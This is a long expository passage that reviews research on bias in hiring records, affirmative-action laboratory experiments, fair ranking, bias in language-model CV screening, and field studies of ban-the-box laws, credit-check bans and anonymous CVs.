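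A model inherits managers' bias if it learns to predict whom they hired, or if the analyst counts everyone they rejected as a failure. In the example with test scores, the 25 qualified people from B whom managers rejected would count as failures, and the records would again show 50 successes in A and 25 in B. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that hiring software often learns from managers' decisions.

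By the same logic, a past preference can count against the group it was meant to help. Suppose a quota leads managers to hire everyone from B but only good interviewees from A. The success rate in the records will be 90% for A and 70% for B. If the employer later drops the quota and relies on a model trained on those records, the model will score applicants from A higher. It would have scored the two groups equally if managers had always hired only good interviewees from both. The quota would have locked in a disparity through the data, even if nobody in B had trained less or lost skills because of it.

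Rambachan and Roth tested their argument on more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. Biased police search Black people on weaker grounds, which adds low-risk Black people to the records. The researchers removed some searches from the data to simulate more or less biased police, and hid the officers' stated reasons for searching from the models. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on whether a search had found contraband placed fewer Black people in the half it rated riskier, while a model trained on whom the police had searched placed more of them there.

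Because the researchers created the bias themselves, the test doesn't show how often reversal happens in real records. It shows that the resulting model treats Black people more favourably than a model trained on less biased searches would, but not that the resulting model is fair.

Kallus and Zhou used data on the same programme but reached the opposite conclusion. They assumed that the data included everything relevant that had influenced police decisions and then imposed a fairness rule, whereas Rambachan and Roth assumed that officers knew things the data lacked and imposed no fairness rule.

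### A hiring model that tries uncertain candidates

An employer can also fill gaps in its records by interviewing people it knows little about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters used CVs to choose about 5% of applicants for interview, and about one in ten of those interviewed joined the company.

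The researchers built two models from the 2016–17 interviews and applied both to later applicants. A conventional model picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is greater for applicants who differ more from past interviewees. Someone with a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of 5 percentage points scores 19.8%, ahead of someone with a chance of 15% and an uncertainty of 1 point, who scores 17%. Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had, and the researchers retrained it as results came in.

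| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters, the conventional model chose better candidates but cut the Black and Hispanic share of those chosen by more than half. The exploring model more than doubled the recruiters' share and still chose much better candidates than they did.

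The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways:

- Among people who did have interviews, they checked whether those with higher scores from the models were more likely to be hired. They were, while the recruiters' preferences predicted almost nothing.
- They estimated outcomes for people without interviews from interviewees with similar CVs, using the same kind of weighting as Kallus and Zhou. This produced the hiring rates in the table.
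- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants at random to strict or lenient recruiters. Among people who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored highly were hired, compared with 6.3% of the rest. The high scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

The weighting would be misleading if recruiters had picked candidates for good reasons that weren't recorded in the data. But candidates picked by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't using such reasons. It also suggests that one of the conditions for bias reversal was missing at this company.

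When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of those chosen fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and quality dropped slightly. They also gave the conventional model a quota that made its choices match the make-up of the applicant pool. Only about 10% of those it chose would have been hired, no better than under the recruiters. Li and colleagues attribute this to the quota's rigidity, because it required about one Black or Hispanic candidate from every 100 applicants, however strong or weak the applicants in that batch were.

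Unlike most research on biased records, this study uses real applicants and outcomes, but the company never used either model. The models could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed. The study defines "quality" as receiving and accepting an offer, so biased interviewers would bias this measure. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few hundred employees, and these showed no sign that recruiters were accepting lower hiring rates to find better workers.

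The exploring model's bonuses shrink as it learns, so extra opportunities for a group last only if its members do well. The Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it chose did not clearly decline over the 16 months of the test. In a separate simulation, the researchers made Black applicants steadily stronger. Both models eventually adjusted, but the conventional one took much longer because it chose so few Black applicants to learn from. When the researchers instead made a minority group's applicants weaker, the exploring model chose far fewer of them.

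## Controlled experiments with people and with hiring software

Experimenters can switch a fairness intervention on and off while holding everything else constant, and can ask employers what they believe about each group. Employers' records rarely allow either. Experiments are therefore good at showing what causes a gap and by what mechanism, but much weaker at showing long-term and large-scale effects. In a laboratory, training for a job means pressing a button during a one-hour session, wages never adjust, and nobody spends years at school or builds a career.

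### Green and purple workers

For *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (2021), Dianat, Echenique and Yariv recruited 268 people for 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine. Half played firms and half played workers, with the workers split evenly into green and purple groups. Participants kept their roles and colours throughout.

In each round, a computer paired firms with workers at random. The worker decided whether to train and the firm decided whether to hire, without seeing each other's choice. The firm did see the worker's colour, and everyone saw how often workers of each colour had trained, and how often firms had hired them, in all earlier rounds. When training cost 200 tokens, at one cent each, the payoffs were:

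| | Firm hires | Firm doesn't hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker trains | Worker 1,600, firm 1,600 | Worker 800, firm 1,200 |
| Worker doesn't train | Worker 1,400, firm 400 | Worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

The firm profits from hiring only if the worker is at least two-thirds likely to have trained, and the worker profits from training only if the firm is at least two-thirds likely to hire. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, as in Arrow's model. Either the worker trains and the firm hires, or neither happens.

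Each session had four stages:

1. For 10 rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, so purple workers lost by training even if a firm hired them.
2. For 10 rounds, training cost everyone 200.
3. Firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, trained or not. It was 200 tokens for 10 rounds (88 participants), 900 tokens for 10 rounds (84 participants) or 200 tokens for 20 rounds (96 participants).
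4. For 10 rounds, there was no subsidy.

The smaller subsidy lowered the firm's break-even point to a 50% chance that the worker had trained. The larger subsidy made hiring profitable whether or not the worker had trained.

In the opening stage, firms hired 84–91% of green workers and 10–17% of purple ones. The later stages went as follows:

| Subsidy | Green / purple workers | Equal costs, no subsidy | During subsidy | After subsidy |
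|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | Hired | 89% / 52% | 73% / 70% | 72% / 42% |
| | Trained | 86% / 50% | 76% / 65% | 80% / 48% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | Hired | 90% / 54% | 72% / 86% | 78% / 52% |
| | Trained | 89% / 58% | 78% / 69% | 83% / 59% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | Hired | 83% / 63% | 69% / 85% | 71% / 63% |
| | Trained | 83% / 75% | 74% / 88% | 80% / 67% |

Equalising the cost of training narrowed the hiring gap but left it at 20 to 37 percentage points. The subsidies then closed or reversed it. Most of the gap came back when the short subsidies ended, 30 points after the smaller subsidy and 26 after the larger.

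After the short subsidies ended, firms hired fewer purple workers than before the subsidies began, which Dianat and colleagues describe as backfiring. But hiring of green workers fell more, so the gap was slightly narrower than at the start. Every session included a subsidy, so the experiment can't show how hiring would have changed without one. The short subsidies closed the gap only while they lasted, and there is no good evidence that they widened it.

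With the long subsidy, the hiring gap fell from 20 points to 8 because firms hired fewer green workers. They hired exactly the same share of purple workers as before, and purple workers trained less than they had before the subsidy.

A 2018 working paper by Dianat and colleagues helps explain the average by leaving out three sessions in which firms had not clearly discriminated once costs were equal. Two of those sessions had the long subsidy. In the other three long-subsidy sessions, firms hired 94% of green workers and 76% of purple ones after the subsidy ended. Combined with the full results, these figures imply that firms in the two omitted sessions hired only about 40% of green workers and 45% of purple ones. The gap in the three remaining sessions probably started above 20 points, so the long subsidy may have done some lasting good, but a gap of 18 points remained.

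### Why firms went back to their old choices

In every round, firms also reported how likely they thought the worker was to have trained, and answering honestly gave them the highest expected earnings. Their estimates for purple workers jumped when training costs became equal, then rose only slightly during the subsidy. Participants made the best available choice, given their stated beliefs, 85% of the time.

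A firm that thinks a purple worker is 60% likely to have trained expects 1,120 tokens on average from hiring, less than the 1,200 from not hiring. A subsidy of 200 raises the figure to 1,320, so the firm hires, but it has no reason to continue when the subsidy stops. Dianat and colleagues calculated that, during the small short subsidy, firms' beliefs would have justified hiring a purple worker without the subsidy 42% of the time. The share was 47% under the large subsidy and 67% under the long one.

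Firms' stubborn beliefs were only part of the problem. Under the small short subsidy, 65% of purple workers trained, just below the two-thirds that firms needed to break even without a subsidy, so a perfectly informed firm would also have stopped hiring them. Under the long subsidy, 88% trained, and a perfectly informed firm would have kept hiring them.

The records on the screen may also have slowed learning, because they included the early rounds in which purple workers had good reason not to train. The screen would have shown that purple workers had trained about 41% of the time by the end of the small short subsidy, and about 64% by the end of the long one. Firms' own estimates for purple workers were more optimistic than these figures, but anyone who relied on the full record would have judged purple workers partly by a disadvantage that no longer existed.

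The gap created by ten rounds of expensive training persisted after those rounds ended, and ten rounds of the 900-token subsidy did not remove it. The high cost directly affected purple workers, but the subsidy went to firms, and purple workers benefited from training only if they trusted firms to respond. About 69% of purple workers trained. The experiment did not include a payment to workers, the remedy Coate and Loury preferred.

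### When a promised job weakens the reason to train

A subsidy for hiring purple workers also encouraged them to train because of how the game rewarded skill. A trained worker earned 200 tokens more than an untrained one if hired, and 400 less if not. With a chance p of being hired, the expected gain from training was

600 × p − 400

which is a loss of 100 tokens when p is 50% and a gain of 140 when p is 90%. More hiring always made training more attractive.

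In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, workers benefit from skills only through a better chance of promotion, so a quota can weaken their incentive to train. Which account fits a real job depends on how much skill still affects earnings after hiring. It matters much more for a salesperson on commission than for someone in a secure job with a fixed salary.

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, tested Coate and Loury's model in the laboratory, with participants playing workers and a computer playing the employers. They easily reproduced most features of the outcome in which a quota removes the stereotype, but not the patronizing equilibrium. In an earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), they attributed this to a "certainty effect", the extra weight people give to a sure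 outcome. In the patronizing equilibrium, a worker who trains is certain of promotion and a worker who doesn't train takes a gamble, so people who dislike gambles may train even when it doesn't pay on average.

In *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) added a stage after the quota ended. Their 90 participants were students in Melbourne, and all of them played workers from the disadvantaged group, B. They made decisions for 10 rounds without a quota, 15 with one and 10 after its removal. Each round began with a randomly drawn training cost between 0 and 100 points, and the better job paid 100 points more than the basic one. The instructions did not mention stereotypes or affirmative action, and participants experienced the quota only as a change in their chances of promotion.

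The researchers used three settings, which differed in the share of each group that employers initially believed to be qualified:

| Initial beliefs about W / B | Predicted share of B training: before / during / after quota | Actual share of B training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 10% | 10% / 40% / 40% | 45% / 51% / 48% |
| 80% / 10% | 10% / 20% / 10% | 41% / 36% / 31% |
| 80% / 40% | 40% / 20% / 40% | 59% / 46% / 48% |

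The bottom row resembles the earlier worked example of the patronizing equilibrium, and participants' behavior changed in the predicted directions. In the last three rounds of each stage, when participants had the most experience, 63% trained before the quota, 38% during it and 50% after it.

This pattern is the reverse of the one with green and purple workers, but it is less firm than it looks in the raw figures. Participants tended to train less as the session went on, whatever the policy. After adjusting for this decline, Feltovich and colleagues found that the quota had no clear effect on training in the bottom-row setting, while removing it increased training. In the other two settings, the quota increased training and removing it made no lasting difference. So the claim that workers train more after a quota ends than during it holds in only one of the three settings, the one in which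 theory predicts that a quota does harm.

In all three settings and all three stages, participants trained more than the theory predicted. If real workers do the same, a quota may remove a stereotype even where Coate and Loury's model predicts it will not. Feltovich and colleagues suggest several explanations, including optimism and a tendency to try harder when conditions change or someone is watching. That tendency would matter less over a career. Because a computer played the employers, the experiment provides little evidence about how quickly real employers would change their minds.

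Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, ran a field experiment that measured actual studying for a school mathematics exam. They paid students according to how well they did relative to others, and tracked how much they practised on a website. A preference for disadvantaged students led most of them to study more and score higher, but the most able did worse. This fits the logic of Coate and Loury's model, since a preference can bring a prize within reach for some people and let others win it with less effort. However, the experiment covered only one exam, not years of preparation for a job.

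### Changing the order of the candidates

Some interventions leave the choice to the employer and change only the order in which candidates appear. On hiring websites that use software to rank candidates, "fair ranking" moves members of an underrepresented group up the list. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether this changes whom people pick.

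The researchers took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half. They replaced the names, then asked 1,079 people to choose four workers from each list, in order of preference. Participants saw the website's ranking, a random order or a fair ranking that placed the women second, fourth and sixth.

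| Job | Women among first choices: website / random / fair | Women among all four choices: website / random / fair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10% / 22% / 28% | 23% / 27% / 29% |
| Event staffing | 16% / 22% / 29% | 30% / 31% / 32% |
| Shopping | 21% / 25% / 28% | 29% / 31% / 33% |

Fair ranking changed first choices a lot but the full set of four only a little. For every job, a random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from dropping the website's ranking and the rest from moving women up.

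The effect of fair ranking also depended on how the candidates' records compared. In the list where the women had records similar to the men's but came last, fair ranking raised the women's share of the four choices for moving jobs from 12% to 22%. Where the men had completed many more tasks, the women's share rose only from 17% to 18%. Where the women had the better records, participants already chose them almost half the time, and fair ranking added little. In about 12% of a sample of written explanations, participants said they were balancing the sexes themselves. A few described favouring one sex for one job and making up for it in another.

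When the researchers swapped the sexes to make men the minority, fair ranking helped men too, so a preference for picking women cannot fully explain the gains for women.

On a real website, each hire adds a completed task to the worker's profile, and participants preferred workers with more completed tasks. Ranking a worker higher early on could therefore lead to further hires after the fair ranking ended. The experiment could not show whether this happens, because participants made isolated choices and nobody did the jobs, so no decision affected the next. It tested whether an intervention immediately narrows a gap, but not whether it locks in bias.

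### Language models that screen CVs

Many recruitment companies now use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to read CVs, and tests of these models have the same limit. Researchers typically submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the answers. They may repeat this thousands of times, but no answer changes the next applicant.

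Developers' training appears to have greatly changed the results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager, with no instruction about fairness, and gave each 24,024 pairs of applicants with typically Black and typically white names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. A field experiment with large American companies had found a 1.6-point gap among human recruiters.

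None of the 13 newer models, released up to April 2026, significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change comes from the training that developers use to shape a finished model's behaviour, but they did not test this. The comparison over time also relies on a single model from 2023.

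A bias in favor of a group that employers used to reject doesn't preserve the old gap. But by Rambachan and Roth's argument, it could disadvantage the group once an employer trains a new model on the resulting hires. Testing this would take at least two rounds of hiring.

Employers can also instruct a language model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked well, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it failed under more realistic conditions. They tested four such instructions on commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and on several open ones. There was little bias with simple prompts, but gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared when the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The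 gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Even with names removed, the models could infer race and become biased when a CV mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions. Asking a model to explain its reasoning didn't expose the bias, because the explanations sounded neutral.

Other tests found the historical bias against Black applicants. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that a Gemma model favoured white and Asian applicants for jobs over Black and Latino ones, while LLaMA 3.2 favoured Asian and Latino applicants over Black and white ones. Two fairness instructions more than doubled the bias in hiring, and some led to every applicant being rejected, which satisfies demographic parity but is useless to an employer.

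The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. In tests of six open models, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that advertisements stressing traits such as assertiveness lowered women's scores, and that coded language suggesting exclusion lowered non-white candidates' scores. These tests stated candidates' race or sex outright, and the explicit label was the main cause of the bias. By contrast, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

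Some of this variation may be instability. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that software for ranking applicants could react as strongly to changes unrelated to race or sex as to changes in either. An employer who tests a model with one prompt and one kind of job advertisement therefore learns little about how it will treat applicants when either changes.

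Karvonen and Marks propose changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. They ran a model on texts about people of different races and sexes and averaged the internal values it produced for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race or sex. As the model processes a new CV, their method shifts the model's internal values along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, which removes much of the information that distinguishes the groups.

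In the open models, this method reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1–3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to a model's internal values, so an employer who rents a commercial model would have to rely on its developer to apply it.

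## Field evidence from hiding information from employers

By 2021, 37 American states and 150 cities and counties had adopted "ban the box" laws, which forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job application forms (Kaestner and Wang, 2024, *Ban-the-Box Laws*). The name refers to the box an applicant ticks to declare a conviction. Employers can usually still check records later, often after an interview or a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records and also narrow racial gaps in employment, because Black men are more likely than white men to have a record.

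### How a group average replaces a missing record

An employer who can't see whether an applicant has a criminal record may guess from the applicant's group. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B have records, and an employer interviews only applicants who seem at least 80% likely not to have one. If applicants must disclose their records, the employer interviews 90 of every 100 applicants from A and 70 of every 100 from B.

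Without the question, every applicant from A looks 90% likely to have a clean record and every applicant from B looks 70% likely. The employer interviews everyone from A and nobody from B. The 70 people in B with clean records lose their interviews, the 30 with records still get none, and the 10 people in A with records now get interviews.

Applications contain other clues, which the employer can combine with the group average by Bayes' rule. Say that 80% of people with clean records have an unbroken work history, compared with 40% of people with records. For an applicant from B with an unbroken history,

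chance of a clean record = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 82%

That is enough for an interview. An applicant from A with a gap in their history has only a 75% chance of a clean record, which is not enough. The employer therefore interviews everyone with an unbroken history, and in both groups 80% of the people with clean records get an interview.

If half of the people with records had unbroken histories, the clue would be less informative. The chance for the applicant from B would drop to 79%, and the employer would again interview nobody from B but would still interview people from A with unbroken histories. The harm therefore depends on how much the groups differ and how much employers can learn from what remains on the form.

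### Fifteen thousand job applications

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr sent 15,220 online applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, mostly in shops and restaurants. The applicants were invented men in their early twenties. Agan and Starr applied in the months before and after ban-the-box laws covering private employers took effect in each place in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, and gave a random half of the applicants a conviction for a minor drug or property crime. They analysed 14,640 of the applications, which went to 4,292 stores in 296 chains.

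Before the laws, 37% of the applications asked about criminal records. Afterwards, 4% did. At the employers that removed the question, the share of applicants who got a call or email back changed as follows:

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law, no record | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Before the law, with a record | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Before the law, all | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| After the law, all | 11.0% | 15.0% |

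The callback gap between white and Black applicants grew from less than 1 percentage point to 4. At employers whose forms did not change, mostly because they had never asked the question, the gap shrank over the same months from 2.7 points to 2.2. The law therefore appears to have widened the gap by about 3.7 points. In the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr report that white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the law and 43% more after it.

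Applicants with criminal records benefited, as the law intended, but white applicants with records gained far more than Black ones, and Black applicants without records were worse off. Employers were calling back more applicants overall by the second round, so the raw figures make the law's effects look better than they were. Adjusting for this, Agan and Starr estimate that callback rates fell by about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and rose by about 2 points for white applicants.

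Half of the invented applicants had criminal records, a larger share than among real applicants. Agan and Starr calculated from a national survey that 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of white men aged 18 to 25 without a degree had a conviction. With those shares, the results in the table imply that callback rates would fall from 11.4% to 11.0% for Black men and rise from 12.6% to 15.0% for white men. The gap would still widen by almost 3 percentage points.

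Such a small difference in conviction rates should hardly have mattered to employers. Employers that asked about criminal records had called back 13.6% of applicants without records and 8.5% of applicants with them. If, once they could no longer ask, they had called back each racial group at the average rate implied by its real conviction rate, they would have called 12.1% of Black applicants and 12.3% of white ones. Agan and Starr conclude that employers exaggerated the racial difference. Alternatively, many employers may have been close to a cut-off, where a small difference can decide who gets an interview, as in the example with groups A and B.

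Employers' reaction to education supports the explanation that they exaggerated how well race predicts a criminal record. Among young men without a degree, 43% of those with a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a high school diploma. Having a GED rather than a diploma predicts a record much better than race does, yet employers treated the two qualifications almost identically both before and after the law.

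The main estimate is barely statistically significant, and with a few changes in the method it narrowly misses the usual threshold. In a letter to Congress published by the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2019), researchers who favour the laws object that Agan and Starr could not assign the law at random, so different trends for Black and white workers might explain the result. The comparison with unaffected employers addresses much of this objection, since a general trend would have appeared there too. A trend confined to employers that had asked about records could still bias the estimate.

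NELP, which campaigns for the laws, also published *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, a critique of the early studies. It blames discrimination by employers rather than the laws. That is a fair point about who is responsible, and such race discrimination is illegal. But a legislator who expects weak enforcement still has to consider how employers will react.

### Effects on employment

Callbacks don't show who gets hired, because employers could reject people with records after the interview, or hire more of them after meeting them. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, looked at employment instead, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households, from 2004 to 2014. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. They compared how employment changed after each law with how it changed in other places in the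 same region, adjusting for each metropolitan area's existing trend.

Employment among young Black men fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. Among young Hispanic men it fell by 2.3 points, although this estimate is less certain. Employment among young white men didn't change overall but rose by 3.7 points where the law covered at least some private firms.

Employment among older Black men without a degree, aged 35 to 64, rose by 2.8 points. Doleac and Hansen suggest that employers wanted to avoid people with recent convictions and so preferred older applicants. If there were two older men for every younger one, employment across the two age groups combined would have risen by 0.7 points. The letter NELP published likewise argues that the laws did not produce a backlash against Black workers in general.

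The loss for young Black men is surprisingly large, because most of the laws covered only government jobs. About 67% of these men were employed before the laws. If a tenth of their jobs had been in government, a 3.4-percentage-point fall in employment would equal half of those government jobs. Doleac and Hansen reply that laws for public employers can also affect private ones. Some large firms voluntarily dropped the question about criminal records, and people with records may have changed where they applied.

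Other researchers found employment gains. Shoag and Veuger compared neighbourhoods with high and low rates of violent crime, assuming that more people in high-crime neighbourhoods have records. After the laws took effect, employment rose in the high-crime neighbourhoods relative to the others. The trade publication HR Dive reports that these gains were concentrated in the public sector and in lower-wage jobs, and that women's opportunities declined. Doleac and Hansen object that the residents of these neighbourhoods may have changed over time. Craigie (2020) studied people with convictions directly and found that the laws made them about 30% more likely to hold a public-sector job.

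These results are compatible with a loss for young Black men, because a law can help people who have records and still hurt people who don't, if they belong to a group that employers suspect of having records.

### Why the employment studies disagree

The estimated loss depends on which survey researchers use. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. After the corrections, the estimated loss stayed about the same in the Current Population Survey, but the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, showed no significant effect. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was too large to attribute to chance.

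Doleac and Hansen preferred the smaller survey because the larger one changed its employment questions in 2008. They also found a loss in the larger survey when they used only the years from 2008 onward. Burton and Wasser found no sign that the difference between the surveys' results came from who took part or how the surveys weighted their answers, and only limited evidence that it came from how often the surveys took place. Their results weaken the case for a loss, because a loss should be easier to detect in a larger survey.

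The estimated effect also depends on the period studied. Kaestner and Wang used the smaller survey but continued to 2019, by which time far more laws covered private employers. For young Black men without a four-year degree, they found that the laws were associated with a fall in employment of 3 to 4 points between 2004 and 2014, much like Doleac and Hansen's result, and a rise of 2 points between 2014 and 2019. Over the whole period, the estimate was a statistically insignificant fall of 2 points.

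One explanation is that jobs were easier to find in the later years, so employers were less able to exclude whole groups. This fits Doleac and Hansen's finding that the loss was larger when national unemployment was higher. But Kaestner and Wang also found that the early loss came mainly from laws covering only state employees, where the effect was implausibly large. They therefore suspect the original result may be spurious.

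They found no consistent gain either, and suggest the laws may change little because they are hard to enforce. In the Minneapolis–St Paul area, 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016 despite a ban. By contrast, nearly all the employers in Agan and Starr's experiment complied, which may be one reason its effects were so clear.

The method of comparison adds more uncertainty. Researchers usually treat everyone in a metropolitan area as covered even if only its main city has a law, which tends to hide real effects. Places also adopted the laws at different times. If an effect grows over the years, comparing a new adopter with an earlier one can give the wrong answer. Doleac and Hansen found a similar loss of 3.1 points when they compared only places that eventually adopted a law, but that comparison relies entirely on differences in timing.

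The evidence that the laws widened the gap in callbacks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced young Black men's employment.

### Bans on credit checks

Several states have also restricted employers' use of credit reports, partly because Black applicants have lower credit scores on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that these bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. A working-paper version also reports that the share of newly hired Black workers who lost their jobs involuntarily rose by 4 points, which suggests that employers made worse matches without the reports.

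Bartik and Nelson argue that hiding a fact hurts the group for which it was most informative relative to the employer's other evidence, whereas the usual explanation relies on group averages. They estimate that interviews and other screening tools are less reliable for Black applicants, so a credit report gave good Black candidates an unusually valuable way to prove themselves. Similarly, in the example with groups A and B, people from B get interviews only if their work histories reveal enough.

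The bans did help people with bad credit. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) studied unemployed people who had recently struggled to pay their bills. The bans raised their job-finding rate by about 28%, and those who found jobs also stayed employed longer. The longer employment is evidence against the bans making matches between workers and jobs worse in general, although Bartik and Nelson studied a different group.

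In *"No More Credit Score"*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag also found that some workers gained and others lost. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, with the largest gains in government and better-paid jobs. But employers also asked for more education and experience in job advertisements. On balance, outcomes worsened relative to other workers for Black people, people under 22 and people whose scores were fairly low but not among the lowest.

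These studies measure different things, so their findings can all be correct. A ban may help a Black applicant with a poor credit report and hurt one with a good report. Whether it narrows the racial gap depends on how many applicants are in each group and how strongly employers react.

### Anonymous CVs

Removing names from CVs can hurt minority applicants, as the other policies can, even though it hides race itself and much of what an employer could use to guess it. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) describes a French trial in which the public employment service invited firms with vacancies to take part, then randomly sent the volunteers either anonymous or ordinary CVs. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

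This may be because the firms were volunteers. A firm that wants to discriminate has little reason to join a scheme that makes discrimination harder, so the participants may already have been treating minority candidates well. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, notes in *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* that participating firms were not representative and that a compulsory scheme might have quite different effects. Anonymity may also have stopped some firms from favouring candidates from disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

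Another explanation, from Behaghel and colleagues, is that employers who know a candidate belongs to a minority may make allowances for weaknesses in the CV. A long gap between jobs, for example, might reflect discrimination by other employers rather than a lack of ability. Without the name, the gap counts fully against the candidate. Removing names therefore doesn't correct for the effects of earlier discrimination on a CV, and may make them matter more.

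Åslund and Skans (2012) studied a Swedish trial of anonymous job applications, comparing parts of Gothenburg's city administration that adopted them with parts that did not. Women and people of non-Western origin were more likely to reach an interview under the anonymous procedure. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because employers could see their origin at the interview. The city chose which departments took part, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

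The two trials are consistent if anonymity helps applicants whose names employers were using against them and hurts those whose names employers were using in their favour. In the French trial the gap widened immediately, but the trial doesn't show whether the candidates who missed out were still worse off years later.

### Adding information instead

If hiding information from employers can widen a hiring gap, giving them more information might narrow it, or at least do no harm. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) studied a national retail company whose 1,363 stores introduced a job test within about a year. Managers had previously chosen workers informally. Minority applicants scored lower on the test on average, so many people would have expected the stores to hire fewer of them.

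Autor and Scarborough report that minority hiring didn't measurably change. The typical worker also stayed in the job at least 10% longer, and the improvement was as large for minority workers as for others. They explain these results by arguing that managers' earlier judgements, though imprecise, had been right on average. If managers already believed that 40 of every 100 minority applicants would do well, and the test confirmed it, they would learn nothing new about the group, but the test would help them pick the right 40 people.

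A test would reduce minority hiring if it understated minority applicants' abilities, or if managers had previously been too optimistic about them. If managers had been too pessimistic, an accurate test would increase minority hiring. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Wozniak in which Black employment rose by 7–30% after employers began requiring drug tests, with the largest gains among low-skilled Black men. The tests let applicants disprove a suspicion of drug use that employers might otherwise have acted on.

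Giving employers more information doesn't always help a group overall. Agan and Starr describe a study by Finlay of states that put criminal records online. Black people without records did better once employers could look them up, but the net effect on young Black men's employment appeared to be negative, because those with records lost more. This is the opposite of the usual warning that hiding records can hurt the group, and it shows why the effect on a group can't be inferred from the effect on its members without records.

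### How long the effects last

None of these studies follows the same applicants for long enough to show that a temporary loss of opportunity became a lasting disadvantage. Agan and Starr used fictitious applicants and tracked replies for eight weeks. The French and Swedish trials covered individual hiring decisions. Friedberg and colleagues measured a longer-term outcome, how long people kept their next job, but they found a benefit.

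Doleac and Hansen reported a growing employment loss over a longer period than anyone else has. They estimated that employment of young Black men was 2.7 percentage points lower in the first year after a law took effect, 5.1 points lower in the second, 4.1 in the third, 8.4 in the fourth and an average of 7.7 after that. The loss for young Hispanic men disappeared after the third year.

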